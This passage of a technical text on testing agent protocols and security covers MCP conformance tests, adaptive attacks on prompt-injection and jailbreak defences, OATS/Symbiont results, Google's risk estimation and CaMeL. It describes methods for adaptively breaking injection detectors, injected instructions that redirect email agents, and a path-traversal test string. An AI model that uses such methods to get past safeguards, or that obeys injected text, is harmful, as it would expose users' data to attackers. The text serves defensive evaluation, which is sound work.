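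An SDK is a library, so the suite cannot connect to it directly, and its maintainers first have to build an example server with it. In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed a server with simple tools, such as one called `say_hello` that returns text and another that returns an image. The first tests were to check little more than whether such features worked. The result therefore describes the SDK as its maintainers use it in an example. A company can build a server on the same SDK and leave out the token check, so that server has to be tested separately. In September 2026, Carleton (2026) introduced a hosted version of the tests for deployed clients and servers.

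### What a reference implementation leaves unsettled

People who want to change the Model Context Protocol (MCP) write a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). SEP-2484 made conformance tests a condition for finishing most proposals that change the protocol's observable behaviour. These proposals already needed a reference implementation. According to SEP-2484, that was not enough because a reference implementation proves that developers can build a feature but shows only "one valid interpretation" of the specification's text.

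Suppose a specification says that a client MUST discard its token when a session ends. The reference implementation, in TypeScript, deletes the token when the connection closes. A Rust developer thinks a session ends when the user logs out. She can read the TypeScript code, but she can't tell from it whether deletion on disconnection is a requirement or just the programmer's choice. She could tell from a test that closes the connection, reopens it and looks for the old token. If she thinks the test is wrong, arguing about it will at least reveal that the specification's sentence is ambiguous.

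SEP-2484 is in force. The official index of Model Context Protocol proposals lists it as Final, with a creation date of 27 March 2026. According to Carleton, the requirement first applied to the specification released on 28 July 2026.

Before a proposal within its scope can become Final, somebody has to add a test scenario to the official suite, and the proposal's reference implementation has to pass it. The scenario comes with a traceability file, which has a row for every MUST, MUST NOT, SHOULD and SHOULD NOT in the proposal. Each row lists the check that covers the requirement or gives a reason for having none. Acceptable reasons include that the suite cannot yet express the test, or that the requirement concerns something that doesn't appear in any message, such as how a client displays text. A failed check on a SHOULD produces only a warning, and a MAY needs no row.

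The proposal's sponsor, a maintainer who sees it through the process, confirms that every requirement has a row. The suite's maintainers, not the sponsor, review the test code. A complete file shows that somebody considered every requirement, but it can still exclude most of them. SEP-2484 gives the example of a file with ten MUSTs and eight exclusions, and tells sponsors to push back if the test author simply stopped early.

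If a conformance test contradicts the specification, the test is wrong. With OpenFlow, by contrast, engineers treated the code as correct. Code that passes a conformance test may still be rough. Model Context Protocol's *SEP Guidelines* require a working prototype but add that "Production quality is not required".

### The SDK tiers

The project uses the suite to sort its official SDKs into three tiers, a system that SEP-1730 introduced. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers* gives the current requirements:

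| | Tier 1, fully supported | Tier 2, committed to full support | Tier 3, experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicable conformance tests passed | 100% | 80% | No minimum |
| New protocol features | Before the specification's release | Within six months | No commitment |
| Sorting of new bug reports | Within two business days | Within a month | No requirement |
| Critical bugs fixed | Within seven days | Within two weeks | No requirement |
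| Stable release | Required, with clear versioning | At least one | Not required |
| Documentation | All features, with examples | Core features | No minimum |
| Policy on updating dependencies | Published | Published | Not required |
| Roadmap | Published | Plan for Tier 1, or reasons for staying in Tier 2 | Not required |

Two of the definitions the table relies on are loose. A stable release is one "explicitly marked as production-ready", for example by a version number of 1.0.0 or higher. That makes production readiness a label the maintainers apply, although Harper and Weinberger had warned that version numbers alone do not indicate it. Security vulnerabilities count as critical if they score 7.0 or more on CVSS, the standard severity scale, but the definition does not specify which version. The Git server's argument flaw scored at least 7.0 under one version and below 7.0 under another,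 so whether the same flaw in an SDK would have had a seven-day deadline depends on the version used.

To move up a tier, maintainers assess their own SDK, submit the evidence and pass the threshold on their latest stable release. The SDK Working Group then decides. According to the group's Model Context Protocol charter, its members are the maintainers of the official SDKs. A separate project owns the test suite and anyone can rerun it, which provides a check on the results. But a tier is closer to a first-party declaration than to a certification.

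Demotion is slow by design. The group may move an SDK down a tier if issues go unaddressed for two months, or if tests on its latest stable release fail continuously for four weeks, so a Tier 1 SDK with a newly broken authorisation check could keep its tier for most of a month. Tier assessments also use a fixed release of the suite, so a newly written test doesn't affect any tier until the assessors adopt a later release.

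Model Context Protocol's *SDKs*, a listing from mid-2026 or earlier, puts TypeScript, Python, C# and Go in Tier 1, Java and Rust in Tier 2, and Swift, Ruby, PHP and Kotlin in Tier 3. Ruby has since reached Tier 1, according to a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog. An earlier post reported that Ruby's version 1.0 already passed 100% of the tests but met only the Tier 2 requirements, so the other rows of the table have some effect on an SDK's tier.

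The four Tier 1 SDKs also met their deadline for new features in July, supporting the new specification on the day it came out (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Servers built with them do not necessarily use it. Model Context Protocol's *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here* (2026) describes test versions in which a Go server reached over the web kept to the older specification unless its developer changed a setting.

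### What the percentage counts

The pass rate covers only the tests that the project considers applicable. It leaves out:

- tests for specification versions other than the one the SDK targets;
- tests that the suite marks as pending or skipped;
- tests of experimental features;
- tests of compatibility with older versions, unless the SDK claims to support them;
- tests whose correctness somebody has disputed, until the maintainers settle the dispute.

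Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they make the percentage hard to interpret. Suppose a suite has 120 tests, of which 20 are excluded, and an SDK passes 80 of the remaining 100, which meets the 80% threshold for Tier 2. Its pass rate over the full suite could be anywhere from 67% to 83%, depending on the excluded tests. The 20 failures might all concern progress messages, or one of them might be the check that a server rejects expired tokens. Every test has the same weight, so an SDK that accepts expired tokens can qualify while another that fails 21 trivial tests does not.

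A real count has the same ambiguity. In August 2026 the company Xuku ran the official suite on its own MCP server, and it describes the result as evidence, "not certification". XukuLLC's *Conformance evidence* (2026) reports that the server passed all 37 scenarios that counted towards the score and four of the other 13 selected. It therefore passed 100% of the scored scenarios and 82% of all 50. The higher figure is fairer here because all nine failures concern an optional extension that the server switches off. Readers can work this out only because Xuku published the whole breakdown, with the exact version of the suite and the commands.

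Xuku also found that results can vary between runs. With an earlier version of the server, one complete run gave 78 passes and two failures, but both failing scenarios passed when run alone. The cause was a race condition, a fault that appears only when events happen in a certain order. After a fix, ten complete runs in a row had no failures. Ten clean runs alone are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a fault that appears in up to 26% of runs, but the evidence that the fix worked is stronger because Xuku had identified the cause.

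The tier thresholds apply to servers and clients separately. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that, in the audit of 19 August 2026, the PHP SDK passed all 67 server scenarios but only 10 of 50 client scenarios, with 38 of the 40 failures in authorisation. These 38 failures may only mean that PHP clients cannot log in to some protected servers, which is inconvenient but safe. A client that logs in without checking whom it is dealing with would be dangerous, but the count does not distinguish between the two kinds of failure. An SDK could therefore meet the Tier 2 threshold with 10 failed client scenarios, even if all ten failures were dangerous.

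The client figure may also be missing. According to the *MCP SDK Tier Audit*, skills.sh's instructions for the assessment, an auditor who finds no client to test should note the gap but not block a promotion for that reason alone.

A repository can show a green tick even when its SDK fails some conformance tests. Maintainers can give the suite a list of known failures, and the automated run then succeeds as long as no other test fails and no listed test has started to pass. This is a sensible way to notice new faults, but the PHP SDK's list includes all 38 authorisation failures, so the tick can appear while they remain.

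### Independent implementations that work together

Developers can also test implementations against each other. With ten SDKs that each provide a client and a server, there are 100 pairings to try, compared with 20 runs of a conformance suite. The extra work provides evidence that a suite cannot, because a suite has one set of authors. If they misread the specification, every SDK that aims for a score of 100% will adopt their mistake. If two teams work only from the specification and their programs communicate correctly, this shows that the text is clear enough on the features they tested. The evidence is weaker if one team copied the other's code or kept asking the other team what it meant.

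The IETF does not generally require running code, despite its motto of "rough consensus and running code". Sheffer and Farrel (2016) note in *Improving Awareness of Running Code* (RFC 7942) that the IETF has published many specifications that nobody had implemented. Its routing specialists once required at least one implementation but later dropped the rule. The working group on inter-domain routing, which handles how large networks exchange routes, still required two independent implementations in 2016.

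RFC 7942 sets out a voluntary alternative, in which a draft specification includes a section on the status of each known implementation. An entry for a protocol like MCPS might read: "Maturity: prototype. Coverage: message signing and replay protection; no revocation. Version: second draft. Updated: 3 March 2026." It would also name the organisation responsible, the licence and a contact. Listing maturity and coverage separately is useful, since a program can be in heavy use and implement only half of the specification. The suggested maturity levels, which run from "research" to "widely used", are less careful, because a widely used program can still be flawed, as the Postgres server was.

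These entries are self-reported. The section opens with a standard notice that nobody has verified the information and that a listing is not an endorsement by the IETF. Sheffer and Farrel ask working group chairs to keep the section from turning into marketing, and want it deleted before the specification is published because it goes out of date.

Interoperability is much better evidence that a specification is clearly written than that its implementations are secure. Two programs that contain the stub `verify`, which accepts every signature, will work with each other and with everyone else's programs, including an attacker's. A strict implementation that rejects malformed messages will have more trouble connecting and may look like the faulty one. Security tests therefore have to include messages that no honest partner would send.

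### Test vectors and Project Wycheproof

A test vector is a fixed input stored with its expected result. Because it is only data, developers can use it with any programming language. Many vectors check that an algorithm gives the right answer on valid input. Project Wycheproof, which began at Google, collects vectors that encode known attacks on cryptographic code.

One of these is the invalid-curve attack on elliptic-curve Diffie–Hellman, a method by which two parties agree on a secret key. In simplified form, each party has a private number $k$ and receives from the other a point $Q = (x, y)$, which should satisfy the equation of an agreed curve:

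$$y^2 \equiv x^3 + ax + b \pmod p$$

The software computes the shared secret $kQ$ by adding $Q$ to itself $k$ times. The usual formulas for adding points on a curve do not contain $b$. If the software never checks that $Q$ satisfies the curve's equation, an attacker can send a point from a curve with a different $b$, on which repeated addition cycles through only a small number $r$ of points. The attacker tries all $r$ possible secrets, sees which one decrypts the victim's reply, and learns the remainder when $k$ is divided by $r$. For example, if the remainders for 3, 5 and 7 are 2, 3 and 2, and $k$ is below 105, then $k$ must be 23. A real key is far larger, but a few dozen such exchanges are enough to recover it if the victim keeps using it.

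The test vector for the check that a public key is on the curve contains a point that is off the curve, with the expected result "invalid". Software that computes a secret from this point fails the test. Without the test, a missing check could go unnoticed for years, because programs that follow the protocol send each other only valid points.

Bleichenbacher and Duong (2016) reported in *Project Wycheproof* that over 80 test cases had uncovered more than 40 security bugs, some of which let them recover private keys from widely used software. They stated that a library that passes the tests is not vulnerable to the attacks the project tries to detect.

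C2SP, a community project that now maintains Wycheproof, has since removed the programs that ran the tests on particular libraries. Outside testing finds a flaw only after a library's developers have committed it, and perhaps released it. C2SP instead wants developers to include the test vectors in their own automated tests and run them on every change.

Designers of agent protocols could publish test vectors too. For MCPS, these might include a message altered after signing and a passport that its issuer has revoked, each with the expected result "reject". For a gateway that restricts file access, they might include the path `/srv/repo/../../etc/passwd`. Test vectors work less well for prompt injection, because a model that resists a listed malicious sentence may still follow a paraphrase, whereas one correct check catches every point that is off the curve.

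### What the specification gets wrong or leaves open

A conforming implementation has every flaw in its specification, so software that passed every test for MCPS would still let prompt injection through. Safer software can even fail a conformance test. For example, a server that rejects agents without credentials fails if the specification requires it to accept them.

SEP-2484 also does not apply to requirements that became final before it took effect. Some of those requirements have tests, but others may not, so a 100% pass rate does not show how much of the specification the suite covers.

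Security measures are often recommended rather than required. SEP-2468, for example, recommends that a login service identify itself in its responses, which helps a client notice when an attacker has tricked it into confusing two services. Under the rule for SHOULD, omitting a recommended measure produces a warning but does not lower the score.

The suite leaves other security behaviour untested. SEP-2484 exempts advice on hardening an implementation and requires no security tests beyond those that each proposal's own MUSTs call for. A rule that a client show the user each tool call before running it would count as display behaviour, which the suite cannot observe. Much of what an operator relies on is also outside the protocol. For example, the `--repository` setting is a feature of the Git server, not of MCP, so a server that ignored it could still pass every conformance test.

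## Testing against attackers who adapt

A conformance suite sends every implementation the same messages, but an attacker whose message fails can rewrite it and try again. A defence that stops every attack in a published collection may therefore still fail against someone who spends an afternoon studying the defence. Testers have to attack it themselves to find out, and their result depends on how much they know, how many attempts they make and what they count as success.

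### Setting up an attack evaluation

After the testers have stated the threat model, they have to decide how much access the attacker has to the model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels:

- With white-box access, the attacker has the model's files and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output.
- With black-box access to scores, the attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to its possible outputs.
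- With access to outputs only, the attacker sees just the final text.

The attacker may also know how the defence works. Security researchers usually assume this, and the assumption is realistic for code in a public repository.

A test also needs to state the attacker's budget, such as a number of attempts, hours of computing time or days of human work. Ten failed attempts show little about what an attacker could do with 10,000. Nasr and colleagues set a high budget, arguing that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours does not offer the kind of protection that cryptography does.

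Testers should define success before they start, because afterwards it is easy to find reasons why an awkward case should not count. Testers of the mail assistant could count an attack as successful when the agent writes a message to the attacker, when the gateway lets the message through, or when the mail server accepts it, and these definitions can give very different success rates for the same runs. Testers also need a reliable way to recognise success. Many evaluations use a language model as the judge, but an attack can fool the judge as well as the defence, so Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand.

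The testers then measure three rates:

- The attack success rate is the share of attacks, or of attack scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that the defence blocks.
- The task completion rate is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent finishes, which testers measure with the defence switched on and again with it off.

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, an assistant that reads 200 harmless emails a day would block two of them. Testers also need to measure task completion separately, because a defence can lower it without raising any alarm. For example, a long warning in the prompt might distract the model from the user's request.

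Finally, the testers report how uncertain the rates are. Schwarz (2025) did this in *Unvalidated Trust*, a study of how commercial models respond to 41 risky patterns of input. He gave each rate with a Wilson interval, a confidence interval that still works when successes are rare. He declared his scoring rules in advance and used a fresh session for every trial, so that one trial could not affect the next. He labelled the results a snapshot from 20 August to 10 September 2025. The study did not test defences, but evaluations of defences could follow the same practice.

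### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

The easiest way to test a defence is to run it against a fixed set of known attacks. Developers can rerun the set after every code change, and anyone can use it to compare two versions of the same defence. But the set usually contains attacks that worked on older models, and the developer of a new defence has often seen them. Some developers even train their defence on similar examples.

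In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses each failure to improve the next attempt. Nasr and colleagues describe this as a loop with four steps:

1. Propose one or more candidate inputs.
2. Score each candidate by how close it came to success.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the method of making candidates, and start again.

Suppose a detector rates a malicious email 97% likely to be an attack. The attacker rewrites the email and the rating drops to 80%, so the attacker keeps that version and continues rewriting it until the rating falls below the detector's threshold. A test with a fixed set of emails would record only that the detector catches the original every time.

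Nasr and colleagues ran this loop in four ways. The gradient method calculates which small changes to the text would help most. In the reinforcement-learning method, a language model writes candidates and is trained on their scores. The model had five rounds per session and 32 sessions for each test case. The search method keeps a collection of promising candidates, which one language model rewrites and another criticises. The fourth method was an online competition in which over 500 people attacked defended agents for $20,000 in prizes.

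### The twelve defences

The researchers, most of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences. Ten target prompt injection. The other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get the model to produce something its developer forbids. The table gives the success rates of the automated attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attack |
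|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds a protective prompt that a program has optimised | 96% to 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | Every case tested |
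| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for malicious text | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for malicious text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether incoming text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Reruns the agent without the user's request and flags tool calls that recur | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

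Original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero. On the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for agents with tools, the researchers themselves measured rates as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2% on the same benchmark. These low rates were valid for the attacks in the fixed tests but did not predict results against new ones.

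Some of the increase may come from how success is counted rather than from adaptation. A rate on a fixed set is usually the share of single attempts that succeed, whereas the reinforcement-learning attack is scored on the best of the five attempts in each session. Counting the best of several attempts raises the rate even if the attacker learns nothing. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one of 160 attempts would succeed 96% of the time. A fairer comparison would give the fixed attacks the same number of attempts.

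Against MELON, the search reached 76% without information about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew the published paper and the code. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing the request that it substitutes in the second run. Once the researchers gave the search that information, it soon found text that acted as an attack in the real run and as harmless data in the second run. A defence that depends on a secret should therefore be tested at least once against an attacker who knows the secret.

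On a selected group of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors as a group succeeded in all of them. The competitors also beat all 40 of the competition's challenges. The prize money came to $500 per challenge, which many criminals could afford. But hundreds of people were working on the same problems, and a single attacker would probably do worse.

The percentages cannot be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each. PIGuard's 71% might reflect a better detector or a less suitable attack. The figures also do not estimate how often an ordinary user would suffer a successful attack, since few attackers put in this much effort. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can still stop unsophisticated attacks and are easy to install.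 The results do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks is not evidence that a defence is robust.

None of the twelve defenses enforces a fixed policy on tool calls, as a permission gateway does. The study also does not cover CaMeL, another design that limits what an agent can do, which five of the researchers helped to develop. It therefore does not show how well such designs resist adaptive attacks. Adaptive tests of them followed in 2026. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, for example, covers Progent. An attacker who knows Progent's design would target the policy, which a language model writes.

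Testing can never prove that a defence is robust. According to Nasr and colleagues, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The strength of that evidence depends on how hard the testers tried to break the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend that developers first attack their own defence by hand, because they know best where it is weak, and then publish it in a form that others can easily attack.

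### What a result of zero allows

Suppose testers make $n$ attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For 560 attempts without a success, the bound is about 0.53%. The result therefore doesn't rule out a true success rate of 0.5%, since testers would still see 560 failures in a row about 6% of the time at that rate.

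An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt can keep trying. If each attempt is independent and succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is $1 - (1-p)^k$, or about 99.3% for 1,000 attempts at 0.5%. Sending 1,000 emails costs almost nothing. So even if all 560 attempts in a test fail, a persistent attacker might still be almost certain to get through.

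Both formulas assume that attempts are independent, which is often untrue. Suppose the 560 attempts consist of 20 attack texts that the testers ran 28 times each. If each text either always works or never does, the repeats add no information, and the test has only 20 independent attempts. The upper bound is then about 14%, not 0.53%. Testers should report the number of distinct attacks as well as the number of runs.

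Averages cause a similar problem in the formula for repeated attempts. If half of all installations can never be broken into and each attempt on the other half has a 1% chance of success, the average chance is 0.5% per attempt. With that average, the formula gives a 99.3% chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts on a randomly chosen installation will succeed, but the true chance is about 50%. Real attackers may also do better than the formula predicts because they learn from failures, or worse because an operator notices them and blocks their messages.

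Neither formula covers attacks the testers did not sample. The bound of 0.53% applies only to attempts of the same kinds, in the same proportions, against the same version of the system. Attackers do not choose at random from the testers' collection. If an attack outside the collection works every time, the true success rate for anyone who knows it is 100%, and no number of runs within the collection would have revealed it.

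The success rate of single-message attacks can be a poor predictor of the success rate of longer ones. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, the success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 2.19% for single messages to 11.16% for attacks that continued over several turns. Against GPT-5.4, it rose from 2.74% to 24.68%. If every message had the same independent chance of success, it would take about 5 single messages to match the multi-turn rate against Claude Opus 4.5 and about 10 against GPT-5.4. Cisco's categories include hate speech and profanity, so these rates do not carry over to prompt injection, but someone testing an agent can also compare single-message and multi-turn attacks.

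### The Open Agent Trust Stack

The company ThirdKey AI publishes the Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS), an open specification for controlling what agents do, and develops its reference implementation, Symbiont. When the model proposes a tool call, a policy engine outside the model allows or blocks it. The agent fills in defined parameters instead of writing raw commands, so the software can reject values that do not fit.

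*Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)* (2026), the record of version 1.3.0, lists several results from attack tests, and ThirdKey AI's announcement, *OATS v1.3.0*, adds one more count. The bounds below assume that the trials were independent and, in the last row, that both unblocked inputs were successful attacks.

| Reported result | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 263 forbidden tool calls ran | 0% | 1.1% |
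| 0 of 560 trials ended in an escape, over four kinds of attack | 0% | 0.53% |
| 333 of 335 argument injections blocked | 0.6% not blocked | 1.9% |

**Refused calls.** The 263 forbidden calls come from 874 runs in which testers tried to make nine hosted models misbehave. The bound for the policy engine should use 263 as the number of trials, because the engine was tested only when a model attempted a forbidden call. Using 874 would give a bound of 0.34%, but at least 611 of those runs contained no such attempt, which the models' own caution may explain. Since the engine is ordinary code, many of the 263 refusals may also repeat the same decision about the same tool, much as a unit test gives the same result each time it runs.

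**Escapes.** The testers who reported 0 escapes in 560 attempts also ran a comparison that many evaluations lack. They used the same lures on Python agents without Symbiont's controls, some of them inside Docker, which isolates a program from the rest of the machine. Those attacks succeeded 88% to 98% of the time, so weak lures do not explain the zero. Symbiont stopped attacks that isolation alone did not stop. The comparison did not include another gateway with a policy check, so it does not show whether Symbiont is better than one.

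All four kinds of attack try to influence which action the agent chooses, for example by getting it to call a tool it should not use. If the trials are divided evenly, each kind has 140 trials and a bound of about 2.1%. The attack set is also fixed, because every system faced the same lures. An adaptive attacker would read Symbiont's public code and the policy in force, then look for permitted calls that serve the attack.

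In an argument injection, the attacker puts something harmful into a value that the agent passes to a permitted tool. For this attack, ThirdKey AI reports 333 of 335 inputs blocked and, in the same line, a "100% bite-rate against hostile inputs". Both figures can be right if the other two inputs were harmless, but the announcement does not explain the difference. If they were attacks that got through, an attacker with the same success rate would have a 50% chance of getting through at least once in about 116 independent attempts.

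ThirdKey AI also reports a weaker result for attacks that work through the content of the text rather than the choice of action. With every part of the filter switched on, GPT-5 still got past it about 16% of the time, compared with 1% to 4% for six other models. At a 16% success rate, ten independent attempts would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once, and even at 4%, fifty attempts would have an 87% chance. The company attributes the gap to a "regex ceiling", a limit on how well filters that match text patterns work against frontier models. If that is correct, more capable models could get past the filter more often, so an operator who changes models should repeat the test. ThirdKey AI deserves credit for including this result in the specification's list of limitations, but readers who see only the "0/560" figure will miss it.

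The meaning of a zero also depends on what the designers trust. In version 1.1.0 of *Open Agent Trust Stack (OATS)*, Wanger (2026) trusts the runtime, the policy and the people who write it, but not the model, the user's input or the tools' output. He excludes flaws inside the tools and deception of the people who approve sensitive actions. Because he trusts the policy, one that allows email to any address would let an attacker steal data without OATS failing by his definition. Wanger recognises that reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be allowed but together leak the file, so OATS tracks the history of a session to catch such combinations. ThirdKey AI lists testing that tracking under load as future work.

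The company ran these tests on its own product, which makes them a first-party assessment in ISO/IEC's terms. The README of Symbiont's *symbi 1.15.1* credits all three preprints behind the results to Wanger, who founded ThirdKey AI, and the announcement names no outside tester. One of the preprints, *Typestate-Enforced Agent Loops* (2026), covers the 874 runs, made in April 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies. Wanger describes the paper as a technical preprint without peer review. He has published the attack prompts, policies and scripts, so anyone with an OpenRouter account can repeat the runs. Repeating them would be a useful check on the counts, but it would use the same prompts.

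The preprint also shows why testers should define a false alarm in advance. Wanger reports that the policy engine refused no legitimate work for eight of the nine models. For the ninth, gpt-oss-20b, it refused something, which he attributes to a misconception by the model that the engine correctly caught. He may well be right, but a user whose task stopped halfway would probably count the refusal as a false alarm, and a definition written before the test would have settled the matter.

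According to Symbiont's README, both of its policy gates have failed closed by default since version 1.14.0, released in May, meaning that they block a call when they cannot evaluate the policy. At least one gate apparently had a less safe default during the April runs, yet no forbidden call ran. The testers may have set the gate to fail closed themselves, or the policy engine may never have broken down during a run. An operator who kept the old default would still have been exposed to forbidden calls when the gate could not evaluate the policy.

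ThirdKey AI asked readers of version 1.1.0 not to treat OATS as "a fully validated system". A month later, in version 1.3.0, it claimed initial results for five of the specification's seven core requirements, while the README states that Symbiont conforms to all seven. ThirdKey AI says its most important next step is an independent implementation in another language that meets the same requirements. That would show whether other developers can build OATS from the specification. Outsiders would still need to run a separate adaptive attack to learn how well either implementation withstands a determined opponent.

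### How Google estimates the risk to its assistants

A company that runs its own assistant can attack it continually, with more access than an outsider would have. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes such a programme for its Gemini models. The threat model covers only the theft of private information through an injected instruction.

Google tests a hypothetical agent that can read and send email. It gives the agent an invented conversation in which the user has mentioned something private, such as a passport number. The user then asks for a summary of the latest email, which the attacker wrote. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the private information to the attacker's address, and fails if the agent only summarises the email. Testers can therefore score the attack by what the agent does, without judging whether its wording sounds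 compromised.

Three automated methods write the malicious emails:

- Actor Critic uses a language model to propose an email and revises it according to the target's estimated probability of giving in.
- Beam Search starts from a plain request, makes random additions and keeps those that raise that probability.
- Tree of Attacks with Pruning searches through ordinary language and sees only the text that the target produces.

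Outsiders usually cannot see the probabilities that Actor Critic and Beam Search rely on. Google gives its simulated attackers access to them because weak attacks would reveal little about how vulnerable the system is.

After an attack method produces an email, Google measures how often that email succeeds across a varied set of conversations. The attacker does not know what the user has said earlier, so an email that works only when the secret is a passport number is less dangerous than one that extracts any secret in the conversation. If an email succeeds in 30 of 100 test conversations, and real conversations resemble them, an attacker who sends it to 10,000 users could expect about 3,000 successes. The same calculation does not apply to sending it 100 times to one user, because those attempts share a conversation and are not independent.

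Risk depends on the attack success rate, how often attackers try, how many attempts the monitoring stops and how much harm each success does. An agent that can pay invoices or delete files needs further test scenarios, because a test with an email that steals a passport number does not show how well the agent resists attacks that target those actions. Google presents the programme as a way to track improvement between versions, and reusing one scenario suits that purpose. The post explains how Google tests Gemini but gives no success rates, so customers cannot tell from it how well Gemini resists attacks. Google does not expect any single defence to solve the problem and combines these tests with monitoring and conventional security measures.

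### Independent tests of guardrails

A buyer comparing commercial guardrails, the controls that screen what enters or leaves an AI system, often has only the vendors' own figures. In March 2026 NSS Labs, a company that tests security products, published a white paper on how to check those figures. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the white paper recommends independent, adversarial tests that reflect real use. These tests should cover the detection of malicious input, controls on data that leaves through the output, and safeguards for agents that take actions. NSS Labs also wants organisations to plan for what happens when a guardrail fails or slows down under load.

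The framework encourages buyers to ask how a vendor tested its controls, who did the testing and under what conditions. A buyer could answer these questions about the OATS results without any new testing. ThirdKey AI ran the tests itself, using a fixed set of lures on hosted models, with policies that the company wrote.

F5, AWS and Microsoft supported the white paper. Their engineers know how businesses deploy these systems, but all three companies sell products that such tests might cover. NSS Labs would benefit from a larger market for testing. These interests don't make the proposal wrong, but they are a reason for buyers to check who pays for a test and whether the vendor can block publication of a bad result.

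NSS Labs also wants the tests to be repeatable, which is hard to combine with adaptive attacks. Using the same list of malicious inputs for every product makes the results easy to compare, but vendors can prepare for the list. Designing new attacks for each product teaches the testers more about that product but makes the results harder to compare. A laboratory could instead vary the attacks while keeping the attacker's resources and the definition of success constant. For example, it might test every product with 10,000 automated attempts and ten days of work by two people with full access to the design, and count a success only when the mail server accepts a message to the attacker's address. Results would still vary somewhat because human testers differ in skill, so the laboratory should also publish which approaches its testers tried and how long each took to succeed.

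## What a security proof covers: the design and the code

Unlike testing, a proof can rule out attacks that nobody has tried, because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. But a proof applies to a precise description of a system, and the code that an operator runs can differ greatly from that description. This is the case with CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that Google DeepMind published in 2025.

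### One request, step by step

CaMeL builds on the dual-LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023. In that pattern, a privileged model plans the work but never reads untrusted text, which is instead read by a quarantined model that has no tools.

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, who designed CaMeL, explain it with a user who asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The user adds that Bob's address and the name of the document are in the meeting notes. CaMeL handles the request as follows:

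1. The privileged model reads the request, but not the notes, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. CaMeL's own interpreter runs the program and fetches the notes.
3. The quarantined model reads the notes and returns an email address and a document name. It can return only values of the type the program asked for.
4. The interpreter attaches labels, which the designers call capabilities, to every value. They record where the value came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, so it inherits their labels.
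5. Before the email tool runs, the interpreter calls that tool's policy, a Python function that inspects the arguments and their labels and then allows or denies the call.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```python
notes = find_meeting_notes()
address = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
name = ask_quarantined_model("the document Bob asked for", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
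send_email(recipient=address, attachment=document)
```

Suppose an attacker has edited the notes and replaced Bob's address with another one. The dual-LLM pattern alone stops the attacker from adding a tool call, but the program's own last line still sends the document to the wrong person. The CaMeL paper points out this flaw and uses the labels to fix it. If the policy requires a trusted recipient, the interpreter stops the email because the address came from an untrusted file.

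Bob's real address would have come from the same file with the same label, so the policy also blocks the legitimate email. The system can then ask the user to approve the address. The designers acknowledge that users who see many such requests may start approving all of them, and Willison has the same concern.

### The guarantee and what it costs

CaMeL's central claim is that untrusted data cannot rewrite the program, and that a tool call runs only if its policy permits it, given the labels on its arguments. The claim assumes that the user's request contains no text from an attacker and the outputs of certain tools are trustworthy.

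A security proof leaves out some harms a user might expect it to cover. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give the example of a PDF with a line telling the reader to forward the file to an outside address. An agent that summarises the PDF may repeat the line, and the user may obey it. They also describe side channels, which reveal a secret without passing it to anyone. If a program fetches a web page once for each unit of a secret number, the page's owner can learn the number by counting the requests in the access log.

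CaMeL's designers measured its effect on task completion with AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: banking, travel, Slack and an office workspace. Each task gives the agent tools and some data. In the attacked version, the data also contains an injected instruction, and the software checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker achieved their goal. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Tallam and Miller give 67% for CaMeL, the figure in the first version of the CaMeL paper.

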